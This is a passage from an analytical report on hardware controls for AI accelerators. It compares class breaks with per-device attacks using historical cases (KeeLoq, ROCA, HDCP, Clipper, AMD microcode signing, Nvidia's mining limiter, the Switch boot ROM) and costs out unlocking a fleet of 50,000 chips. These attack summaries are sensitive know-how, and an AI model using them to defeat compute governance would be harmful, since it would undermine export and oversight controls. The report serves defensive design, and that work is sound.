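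The other findings affect older methods still in use, and the details are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

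None of these statements names the weak methods, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer them from the official advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA and the larger P-384 curve might serve as a stopgap. These are one expert's inferences, and the details may turn out to be different.

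Whether the maker of an AI chip can replace a vulnerable method depends on where the method is stored. In Petrie's design the licence check is in the firmware, so the maker could switch licences to ML-DSA with an update. But the check on the firmware itself is in the boot ROM, which cannot be updated. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns owners of national security systems that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the fixed components on which a device's other checks depend) may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and tells them to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

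That advice is sensible for a government department that wants secure equipment, but a regulator can hardly expect an adversary to return 50,000 working accelerators because their hardware controls have become easier to bypass.

Some proposals would fix even more of the cryptography in silicon. Ansari describes an off-switch design in which small circuits of about 40,000 transistors check elliptic-curve signatures against public keys hardwired into the chip. If those circuits used a 256-bit curve and Valsorda is right, the design would need new cryptography before anyone built it. Switching to ML-DSA would make each circuit handle far more data, because an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a signature on a 256-bit curve.

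Designers of new chips can still prepare for this kind of failure. CIRG recommends the highest security level that an application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. A boot ROM could require two signatures of different types on every firmware release, so an attacker would have to break both. CIRG's advice to make methods quickly replaceable is harder to follow in a boot ROM, because an attacker could exploit the mechanism for replacing the signature check.

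A newer method may not be secure either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, but if a chipmaker had already put it in a boot ROM, the chipmaker could not have removed it.

### Backdoors in design or manufacture

An attacker can also plant the flaw from the start. A hardware backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden change to a chip's circuits that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. In a governed accelerator, the signal might switch off the licence check. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing.

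Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial firms will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence logic. Well-funded groups outside government can also use selective physical attacks, such as power measurements and voltage glitches. States have laboratories that can edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but Ansari thinks they could not do this to thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or production would reach every chip in the run, and Ansari considers such sabotage the more serious threat from states.

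Ansari doesn't estimate the price of either option. A backdoor clearly scales well, but the claim that physical attacks scale badly is less certain, because how they scale probably depends more on skilled labour and the unknown yield than on the price of ion-beam time.

A backdoor also has drawbacks for the attacker. The saboteur has to act before the factory makes the chips, possibly years before anyone knows which country will want to unlock them, whereas an attacker can find a firmware flaw after delivery. The state with the strongest motive may also lack access to the factory. Ansari notes that TSMC in Taiwan dominates the most advanced manufacturing, and that Samsung and Intel are the only other producers. An outside state would have to recruit an insider or break into a supplier. Defenders have few sites to guard, but a single successful attack could put a backdoor in every chip that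 a site makes.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes ways to protect production of the flexHEG's guarantee processor. Factory machines could require authorisation from an international body before making any other design. Inspectors from rival blocs could watch the production line. The organisers could also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not count on buying it.

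Their plan includes detailed tests on a random sample of devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If inspectors test a fraction p of all devices and n of them contain a backdoor, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being inspected, the chance that inspectors examine at least one corrupted device is about 10% when 100 are corrupted and 63% when 1,000 are. For 50,000 it is practically certain. Sampling therefore works best against the large-scale sabotage that a class break would require. But the inspectors still have to recognise the backdoor. They would compare images of the chip with the approved design, and if the saboteur altered the design before approval, the two will match and the comparison won't reveal the backdoor.

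To catch that, someone has to find the flaw in the design itself. Aarne and Petrie argue that even published designs can hide subtle faults, citing long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states review the design together and make the designers justify every choice. States that still don't trust each other could each supply their own security processor, with the device locking if the outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then fail unless the other had a matching one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends layering several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm.

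## Which attacks fall between the two kinds?

A stolen signing key can unlock 50,000 chips, whereas a circuit edit unlocks only one. Many real attacks are harder to classify because people tend to confuse how many devices share a weakness with how much work each additional device takes once an attacker has beaten the first. A headline about a flaw in ten million chips gives only the number of devices affected. For an owner with a whole fleet to unlock, the marginal cost c of each additional device matters more.

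| What the attack relies on | Little work on each further device | Much work on each further device |
|---|---|---|
| Something that many devices share | KeeLoq remote controls: a manufacturer's key lets an attacker copy its remotes by radio | ROCA: faulty software gave millions of chips weak keys, but an attacker must crack each key separately |
| Secrets that differ from device to device | HDCP video links: the keys of about 40 devices reveal all the others. Attestation: one server's stolen key vouches for other machines | Ion-beam work on one chip after another |

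The top left corner is a class break, and the bottom right is a per-device attack. The other two corners are mixed cases: a widely shared flaw can still be very expensive to exploit, and compromising one device can still compromise others even when each has a unique key.

### Physical work on one device that opens the rest

The attack on KeeLoq is a class break, but it began with laboratory measurements of a single device. KeeLoq is a cipher (a method of scrambling data with a secret key) used in remote controls for garage doors and cars. The remote sends a different code with each press of the button, so a thief who records one code cannot simply replay it.

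Each remote has its own key. A receiver has to recognise remotes that its owner buys later, so it typically calculates a new remote's key from the remote's serial number and a manufacturer key. Every receiver of that make therefore contains the manufacturer key.

In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008), Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues measured the power consumption of commercial KeeLoq products. Measuring a remote gave them that remote's key. This is a per-device attack, because each remote must be measured separately. But measuring a receiver gave them the manufacturer key, and with that key they could copy a remote from a distance after overhearing at most two of its transmissions.

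*KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* describes an attack that Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues developed over about two years, although it looked almost straightforward in hindsight. They spent a surprisingly long part of that time analysing the hardware, and almost all the effort went into the first success.

KeeLoq was weak because ordinary customers had a device that could recognise every remote. A regulator could repeat the mistake by giving each data centre a licence server that calculates any chip's key from a master secret. The owner would then need to measure only the server to get every chip's key. Petrie's design avoids this by using public-key signatures.

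### One flaw, but a separate bill for each key

The opposite mixture appeared in 2017 in products from Infineon, whose security chip Tarnovsky had opened with an ion beam. The weakness, called ROCA, affected RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method. An RSA private key is built from two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product, N, and RSA is secure only if nobody can recover p and q from N.

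Finding large random primes is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software library seems to have taken a shortcut and constructed them to a pattern:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M).

Here M is a known number, the product of at least the first few dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a vary from one prime to another. In a 512-bit RSA key each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has only 62. The library therefore chose from about 2^99 possible primes instead of about 2^256.

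That is still far too many to try one by one. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that left fewer values of a to guess. For each guess, a known mathematical technique either produces the rest of the prime or shows that the guess was wrong.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards and Trusted Platform Modules. The library was in products that had passed demanding security certifications. Anyone could identify a weak key from its public half within microseconds. *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the announcement by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre behind much of the work, reported about 760,000 confirmed weak keys.

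But every key had its own pair of primes, so cracking one chip's key would not help crack another's. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst-case cost of cracking one key. On average, an attacker would pay half as much.

| Key length | Rented Amazon computers | Electricity only, on the attacker's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | $40,305 | $944 |
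| 3,072 bits | about $8 × 10^27 | about $2 × 10^26 |
| 4,096 bits | about $370 billion | about $8.6 billion |

(The 4,096-bit keys are easier to crack than the 3,072-bit ones because the library used a much larger M for them, which left less of each prime unknown.)

Suppose 50,000 accelerators had device keys from this library, whose flaw is equally common in 1,024-bit, 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys. If the keys were 1,024 bits long, cracking them all on rented computers would cost about $1.9 million, or $38 a chip. The attacker would still have to do the work 50,000 times, but at that price the attack would be practically as bad for the regulator as a class break. With 2,048-bit keys, it would cost about $1 billion, two-thirds of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. With 3,072-bit keys, the attack would be hopeless.

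A state with its own computers might count only the electricity column, which would lower the 2,048-bit total to about $24 million, excluding the cost of the machines. The job would take one core of the processor the researchers used roughly 3.5 million years, so a million cores would need about three and a half years, longer than the three-year working life assumed for an accelerator. Newer processors would shorten this.

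The 2,048-bit price is also an extrapolation. Nemec and colleagues cracked randomly chosen keys at the two shorter lengths, but for 2,048 bits they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and cracked the 24 they knew would be easiest, each within a week. They estimated the time for an ordinary key from the number of guesses it would need. The work can be divided among computers, so an attacker can finish sooner by renting more of them. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, gave a worst case of 17 days for a 2,048-bit key with 1,000 rented machines, and 45 minutes for a 1,024-bit key.

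ROCA also had an advantage over ion beams for an accelerator's owner, because it needed only the public key. The owner would not have to open the chip, so cracking the key could not damage it.

Estonia could repair much of the harm. More than half of the ordinary identity cards that Nemec and colleagues sampled there had weak keys, and according to *ROCA* (2017) the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates. Trusted Platform Modules were harder to repair because each contains a permanent key that it uses to prove it is genuine. Nemec and colleagues thought organisations would have to replace whole laptops, which, like Estonia's repair, relied on willing owners.

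### Unique keys that give each other away

HDCP is a copy-protection system for video links, such as the cable between a disc player and a television. Every device had its own key, and the system could blacklist leaked keys. A pirate who extracted the key from one television could seemingly use only that key, and only until it was blacklisted.

But the keys were related. The designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which ruled out the usual public-key methods, so they invented one that needed fewer gates. A central authority gave each device a public list of 40 digits, half of them ones and half zeros, and a private list of 40 large numbers. When two devices connected, they swapped public lists. Each device then added up its own private numbers in the positions where the other's public list had a one. Both got the same total, which served as their shared secret.

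The totals matched because the authority calculated every private list from one secret table. A version with two entries instead of 40 shows how this worked. Let the secret table be

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 3 |

A device with the public key (x, y) receives the private key

x × (2, 5) + y × (5, 3).

So device A, with public key (1, 1), gets the private key (7, 8). Device B, with public key (1, 2), gets (12, 11). When they connect, A calculates 7 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 23, and B calculates 12 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 23. The results match for any pair of devices because the table is symmetric, with 5 in both off-diagonal positions.

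Now suppose an attacker opens A and B and reads their private keys. B's public key is A's with one added to the second entry, so the difference between their private keys must be the second column of the table:

(12, 11) − (7, 8) = (5, 3).

Taking that away from A's private key leaves the first column:

(7, 8) − (5, 3) = (2, 5).

The attacker now has the authority's whole secret. If device C announces the public key (2, 1), the attacker can calculate its private key as 2 × (2, 5) + (5, 3) = (9, 13) without touching the device. A and a forged C would then get the same number when they talk to each other. A would calculate 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 22, and the forged C would calculate 9 × 1 + 13 × 1 = 22.

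The attack works only if the two opened devices' public keys are not multiples of each other. If B's public key had been (2, 2), its private key would have been (14, 16), which is double A's, and the attacker would have learned nothing new from opening B.

In the real system the table had 40 columns and the arithmetic wrapped round at 2^56, as a clock does at 12, but the weakness was the same. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that 40 suitable pairs of public and private keys would reveal the master secret within seconds on a desktop computer. A random set of 40 pairs was enough about 30% of the time, a set of 44 about 94%, and a set of 50 almost always. Devices gave out their public keys freely, so an attacker could check that a set would work before opening any of the devices.

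The attacker might not need to open any devices, because the licence agreement let manufacturers buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. Crosby and colleagues said the authority was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every licensee. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson, who found weaknesses separately, told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks.

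The blacklist would not have helped against an attacker with the master secret, who could make new keys that were not on it or build a device that repeated back whatever public key it had just received. Crosby and colleagues also considered having the authority sign each public key. That would have stopped attackers from inventing new devices, but they could still have calculated an existing device's private key and copied its signed public key.

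None of this seems to have changed the film industry's plans, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a commentary published about five years later. Then in 2010 someone leaked the master key for HDCP version 1, as *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) recounts.

The total cost of attacking such a system rises with each device up to about the fortieth, then hardly increases. If accelerators used keys like these, destructive laboratory work would be worthwhile, as it would be with a shared secret. Ruining 50 chips at $30,000 each would add only $30 per chip across a fleet of 50,000. A maker's assurance that every chip has a unique key is therefore of little use without information about how the maker generated the keys. Seeing thousands of the keys should not make the next one any easier to guess.

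### One key that vouches for many machines

Extracting one chip's key can cause damage beyond that chip, even if the key reveals nothing about other keys. Suppose an owner extracts the key from chip 17. If verifiers accept any attestation signed with a genuine chip's key, the owner can run a thousand machines with no controls and use chip 17's key to sign attestations for all of them.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated something close to this on server processors. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable setup at about $170,000. With the key, they could sign reports for machines that had none of Intel's protections. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU workloads outside the protected environment, by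 presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own.

Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The researchers had also attacked AMD processors, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, for the same reason. A regulator who suspects the data centre's operator therefore has no protection against these attacks.

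The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key of this kind because its certificate ties the key to the processor it came from (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). But somebody has to notice the theft and report it, and the manufacturer may take time to act. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing the machines should certify them itself, so that it can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. This would help a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts. But the scheme assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the machines, so it does not cover a governed accelerator whose owner is the attacker.

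How much the attacker gains depends on how long the key lasts and how many machines share it. If extracting a key costs K dollars, and the key then vouches for m machines for T days before revocation, the cost per machine per day is

K / (mT).

If K is $30,000, the price of one ruined accelerator, and the key serves 1,000 machines for 30 days, each machine costs the attacker $1 a day. If the regulator accepts only one machine per key, the cost rises to $1,000 a day, so the attacker would spend the price of an accelerator to keep one machine running for a month.

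Detection therefore depends largely on whether the verifier counts how often each chip appears. Each of Petrie's licences names one chip, so a thousand requests from chip 17 should stand out. But if many verifiers each see one attestation and never compare records, nobody may notice that the same chip appears to be in a thousand places.

### What did the second device cost?

For most reported attacks, the most useful question is how much money or work a second device would take, since published prices often cover only the first. The $1,000 that Chuang and colleagues quote is for equipment, which an attacker can reuse, so a second server would require mainly labour. Tarnovsky's later Infineon chips took him hours instead of months. Attacking another KeeLoq remote requires a short wait near the garage where it is used, and breaking another 2,048-bit ROCA key costs about another $20,000.

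Classifying the attack on HDCP requires counting well past the second device, which took as much work to break as the first, because only at the forty-first did the extra work fall to zero. Classifying an attack that uses a stolen attestation key also requires specifying a time period. Attacking a second machine takes almost no extra work until the manufacturer revokes the key, and after that the attacker has to extract another.

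The question also applies to accelerators already on the market. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) covers an attack on a card that Nvidia built as a weaker version of its A100. If every card needs its own timed glitch, someone with 50,000 of them would have to hire technicians and build test benches. If glitching one card yields a key or a file that unlocks the others through software, unlocking each additional card costs almost nothing.

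## Have earlier locked devices fallen one at a time or all at once?

Four earlier hardware controls closely resemble those proposed for AI chips: a US government encryption chip from 1993, the signed updates in AMD's processors, Nvidia's attempt to slow cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. In all four, the first break to become public worked on every device of its kind, and nobody had to cut into a chip to use it. After the shared flaw in the Switch was fixed, attackers had to open and solder each revised console individually.

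### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls strongly but left police a way to listen in. Like a governed accelerator, it belonged to one person and worked partly for someone else. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is an account from the attacker's side by Matt Blaze, who in 1993 was starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone attachment with ordinary encryption until the government persuaded it to use Clipper instead, and it was the only company that ever built a full product around the system.

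Each chip had a secret of its own, the unit key. Two agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct it. All the chips also shared a family key. At the start of a call, the sending chip produced a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or changes (16 bits).

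The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. Police tapping the call could remove that outer layer, read the serial number, obtain the unit key from the two agencies and recover the call key.

A user who left out the LEAF would have had strong encryption that the police could not open. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a LEAF that passed a check. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the encrypted call key in the LEAF was real. It could test only the checksum, which depended on the call key and on a value that changed with each session.

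The chip's tamper-resistant packaging protected the cipher, the family key and the checksum method, but Blaze's attack needed none of them. The National Security Agency had given him a sample card containing a related chip. He experimented with its normal functions and found that about one in every 2^16 (65,536) random blocks would pass the checksum. A user could test random blocks until one passed, a search Blaze called "a very low barrier even in 1993", and send that block in place of the real LEAF. The other chip would accept the call, but the police would get nothing useful.

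At an assumed 100 tries a second, the search would take about 11 minutes on average. A 32-bit checksum would have increased that to about 16 months. But the serial number, encrypted key and checksum already filled all 128 bits, so a longer checksum would have needed a new format, and chips already in use would probably have rejected it.

Once an attacker had worked out how to defeat one Clipper chip, the same method worked on a second with no further research. The attacker still had to wait before each session, because a false Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) that passed the check for one call key would not pass for the next. Someone who stole the family key and knew the checksum method could have avoided the wait by constructing a false LEAF directly, but after Blaze's discovery there was little reason to do so.

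Blaze wrote up the attack in April 1994, a year after the announcement, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications while keeping lawful wiretaps possible. That was true only of users who didn't cheat. Frankel and Yung reported further attacks on the actual Clipper design in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

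Blaze thinks other problems besides the flaw contributed to Clipper's failure. Software could increasingly encrypt calls at almost no cost, while Clipper needed special hardware, and the government's database of keys would have attracted attackers. The government had given up on Clipper by the end of the decade.

An attestation from chip 17 would be much harder to fake, because the regulator has the chip's public key on file and can check a full digital signature. A Clipper chip had no such record of the chip at the other end of the line.

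### AMD's microcode

AMD's processors did check full digital signatures, but AMD made a mistake in the check. The signatures protect microcode, the internal instructions that determine how a processor carries out a program. AMD can correct microcode with signed patches, and the processor should reject anyone else's. The mistake matters to cloud customers because AMD's server processors have a feature, SEV, meant to keep a customer's data private even from the company operating the machine.

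A signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file, not the file itself, so it will also fit any other file with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated its fingerprints with CMAC, a function designed for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. The Google researchers who found the flaw explained that anyone who knows the key can follow the calculation and adjust a changed file so that its fingerprint stays the same (quoted in Solar Designer, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*).

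A toy version with single digits shows why. Start at zero, add the first digit of the message, multiply by a secret number and keep only the last digit of the result. Then do the same with the next digit. If the secret is 3, the message 4, 2 gives

3 × (0 + 4) = 12, keep 2; 3 × (2 + 2) = 12, keep 2.

The fingerprint is 2. Suppose an attacker who knows the secret wants the message to begin with 8. The first step gives 24, so the attacker keeps the 4 and needs a second digit that makes the fingerprint 2 again. Zero works, because 3 × (4 + 0) = 12. The messages 4, 2 and 8, 0 therefore have the same fingerprint. CMAC uses far larger numbers and a real cipher, but someone with the key can make the same kind of correction. A proper hash function, the usual tool for fingerprints, has no secret key that would make this possible.

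All the processors needed the same CMAC key to get the same fingerprints. Google's researchers pointed out that an attacker could therefore read the key from one processor, perhaps with an electron microscope or power measurements, and use it against all the others. But the key was already public. The researchers noticed that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key from a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With this key they could create false public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's, and altered patches that matched genuine signatures, without needing AMD's private signing key.

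The flaw had been in AMD processors since Zen 1 went on sale in 2017, about seven years before Google reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave manufacturers a fix in December, and one of them, ASUS, mentioned it on a download page in January, before the planned announcement on 3 February 2025. AMD added the newer Zen 5 processors to its bulletin in April. *EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025), a talk by the discoverers, describes the attack as working on every generation from Zen to Zen 5.

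Repeating the attack on another machine takes very little work. The attacker needs administrator rights, which an owner already has. Club386's *AMD discloses Zen 5 CPU microcode vulnerability* notes that the altered microcode disappears at each restart, but a start-up program could load it again.

AMD could repair the faulty check on processors already sold, even though it was in permanent memory. Its update replaces the checking routine early in start-up, before the main cores can load a malicious patch. Permanent code can therefore sometimes be repaired, if the designer has left a trusted way to override it. Distributing the repair was harder, because a complete fix needs new start-up firmware from each computer's manufacturer, according to the Ubuntu operating system's guide *EntrySign* (2026). In April 2026, Ubuntu was still making special arrangements for machines without that firmware.

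A cloud customer can ask for an attestation that the machine has AMD's fix and go elsewhere if it doesn't, but an owner who wants to keep the flaw can choose not to install the fix. Kollenda explains in *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk about how AMD's microcode works, that researchers use unpatched systems because they still accept custom microcode.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent on a graphics processor began in February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for scarce graphics cards. Miners make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the hash rate is how many they make per second. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by about half. The detection was in the driver, the software through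 which a computer uses the card.

Nvidia was confident that owners could not remove the RTX 3060's hash rate limit. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes the company describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card went on sale on 25 February, and less than three weeks later Nvidia itself released a driver that lifted the limit.

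The driver, version 470.05, was a preview for developers and testers that accidentally included code for Nvidia's internal use. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver carried its signature, which the card accepted, and had no expiry date, and because too many people had copies. Users did not have to alter the driver or the card's firmware. The Japanese outlet PC Watch, quoted in XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*, said anyone could unlock the card "with a little effort".

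The leaked driver helped large mining operations less than people with a card or two at home. It ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Nvidia's remaining checks also looked for cards on a narrow connection to the computer and cards with no monitor attached, both common in mining farms. A home user could easily satisfy these checks, but a farm would have had to change the set-up of each card, even though the flaw was in software the cards shared.

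Nvidia's fix applied only to new cards, so cards already sold could keep using the leaked driver. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or later, as Smith reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned one or two fuses in each new chip to block older card firmware, and that the newer firmware then required the newer driver.

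Rollback protection that only compared release numbers would have let the leaked driver through. That driver, 470.05, was older than the repaired 466.27 but had a higher number, because Nvidia was developing several branches of its software at once. Rollback protection needs a separate security number that goes up with each important fix, whichever branch the fix appears in.

In late May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. This version of the limit failed gradually. 2Miners, which runs a mining pool, tested successive versions of the NBMiner program on the RTX 3080 Ti, another limited card. Without the limit, the card could make about 116 million guesses a second.

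| Mining software | Release date | Million guesses per second | Share of full speed | Cards needed to match one unlimited card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | – | 64 | 55% | 1.8 |
| NBMiner 39.0 | 15 August 2021 | 77–78 | 67% | 1.5 |
| NBMiner 40.1 | 24 November 2021 | 83–85 | 72% | 1.4 |
| NBMiner 41.0 | 8 May 2022 | 115–119 | about 100% | 1.0 |

The mining company NiceHash announced its own full unlock on the same day, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Nvidia had put a stronger version of the limit on two models released in 2022, but NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed too, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported. This time mining farms benefited fully, since the cards in 2Miners' test used the same narrow connections as farms, and unlocking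 another card took only a software download.

The people attacking this limit had a commercial motive. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn around $5 a day in profit. If the limit halved that, removing it was worth about $2.50 a day per card, or $125,000 a day for an owner of 50,000 cards. Even so, the first full software unlock came nearly a year after the wider limit arrived.

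Four months after that unlock, Ethereum stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022 without mentioning it in the driver's release notes. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to over 103 million guesses a second on a mining method nearly identical to Ethereum's. The limit never made mining impossible, but it made these cards less profitable for most of the time they could mine Ethereum.

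Unlike the mining limit, offline licensing would not require the chip to distinguish one kind of work from another, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build. Miners could try to disguise their calculations as something else, but a disguise would not help against a licence meter that counts clock cycles regardless of the program running. But the licence would rely on signed releases, as the mining limit did, and an internal test version without the licence check would be as hard to recall as driver 470.05.

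### Two generations of the Nintendo Switch

Nintendo's Switch console allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack on almost the same product. It went on sale in March 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip that was supposed to run only Nintendo-approved software. Each console had some secret keys of its own, but all the early ones had the same boot ROM.

In April 2018 Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched published a flaw in that boot ROM. The chip had a recovery mode in which it accepted data over USB. For one type of request, the boot ROM did not check whether the data would fit in the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote nearby memory and let an attacker take control before the chip had checked any signature. The unique keys did not prevent this, because the attacker's code ran on the chip that held them.

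Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then. Burning fuses could correct small mistakes in the Tegra X1's boot ROM, but only at the factory, so neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could repair a console already sold. To run the attack, the owner of an early Switch needed a USB cable, a free program and a cheap piece of metal to put the console into recovery mode. Owners had to repeat the attack after each full shutdown, but hobbyists soon built small plug-in devices that did this automatically.

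By the summer of 2018, new consoles had the fix, which stopped attackers from taking control of the boot ROM over USB, and in 2019 Nintendo moved to a revised version of the chip. No comparable public method worked on revised consoles with up-to-date software until modification chips arrived in 2020. A technician has to open the console and solder in a modification chip. The modification chip then uses a voltage fault to get past a security check at each start-up, like two of the attacks on the RP2350. Hobbyists later made a version with the RP2040, the RP2350's predecessor, on boards costing a few dollars.

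Suppose unlocking an early console takes two minutes, and opening a revised one and fitting the chip takes an hour. Unlocking 50,000 early consoles would take about 1,700 hours, which one person could do in a year. Unlocking 50,000 revised consoles would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year, and the soldering would ruin some consoles.

That is about 30 times as much labour, but at $50 an hour it is still only $50 a console. That might deter someone who wants free games, but it would not deter the owner of a $30,000 accelerator. Closing the shared flaw turned a class break into a per-device attack, but the attack stayed cheap because a power disturbance was enough to get past the check. Nobody has published a modification chip for the H100, and fitting one could be harder than on a console, but the voltage glitch on Nvidia's CMP 170HX suggests that the company's data-centre designs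 are not immune to glitching.

### How much can these failures prove?

The first public break came in less than three weeks for the RTX 3060, in about a year for Clipper and the Switch, and after about seven years for AMD's microcode. That range is too wide to give a useful average for AI chips. These cases also don't show how often locked devices fail, because people write about a lock mostly when somebody has broken it.

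Some locks have held up much better. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and for more than ten years the public had no way to run pirated games on it. This may be partly because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists one less reason to attack the console. Rohlf writes that the Secure Enclave, the separate security processor in Apple's iPhones, has "largely held up" in recent years. But Rohlf warns against taking too much comfort from this, since a state trying to get around export controls would invest far more than people who unlock iPhones.

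Class breaks are also more likely to be publicised, because a software exploit can be shared with millions of people, while opening a single chip in a laboratory produces much less that others can use. Suppose attackers defeat 20 products, ten by class breaks and ten by per-device attacks. If the public hears about all ten class breaks but only two of the per-device attacks, class breaks will seem five times as common, even though the numbers are equal. Class breaks could also be undercounted, since a state that found a flaw like AMD's would have good reason to keep it secret, and outsiders would not know how many such flaws are in use.

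Most of the known attackers also had little choice of method. Blaze had a sample card and a computer, and the people attacking the Switch mostly wanted something they could share with other owners. They would have looked for cheap flaws in shared code even if an ion beam could have opened each device reliably. A state can afford to try both methods at once, but it has more to gain from a flaw in shared code than a hobbyist does, because one success would work on its whole fleet. A larger budget is therefore a reason to expect more physical attacks, but not fewer class breaks.

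In these four cases attackers first used something all the devices shared, and on the Switch they turned to physical work after the maker had closed the shared flaw. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a counterexample, since all five successful attacks on it were physical. Its start-up code is short and public, so a software mistake was less likely to go unnoticed. An accelerator's boot ROM could be just as short, but the firmware that checks licences and runs the chip would be much larger and would change with every update. Unless the maker can keep the licence check separate from the rest of that code, a governed accelerator would probably first fail more like the early Switch than like the RP2350.

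## How many chips must be broken, and must the attack stay secret?

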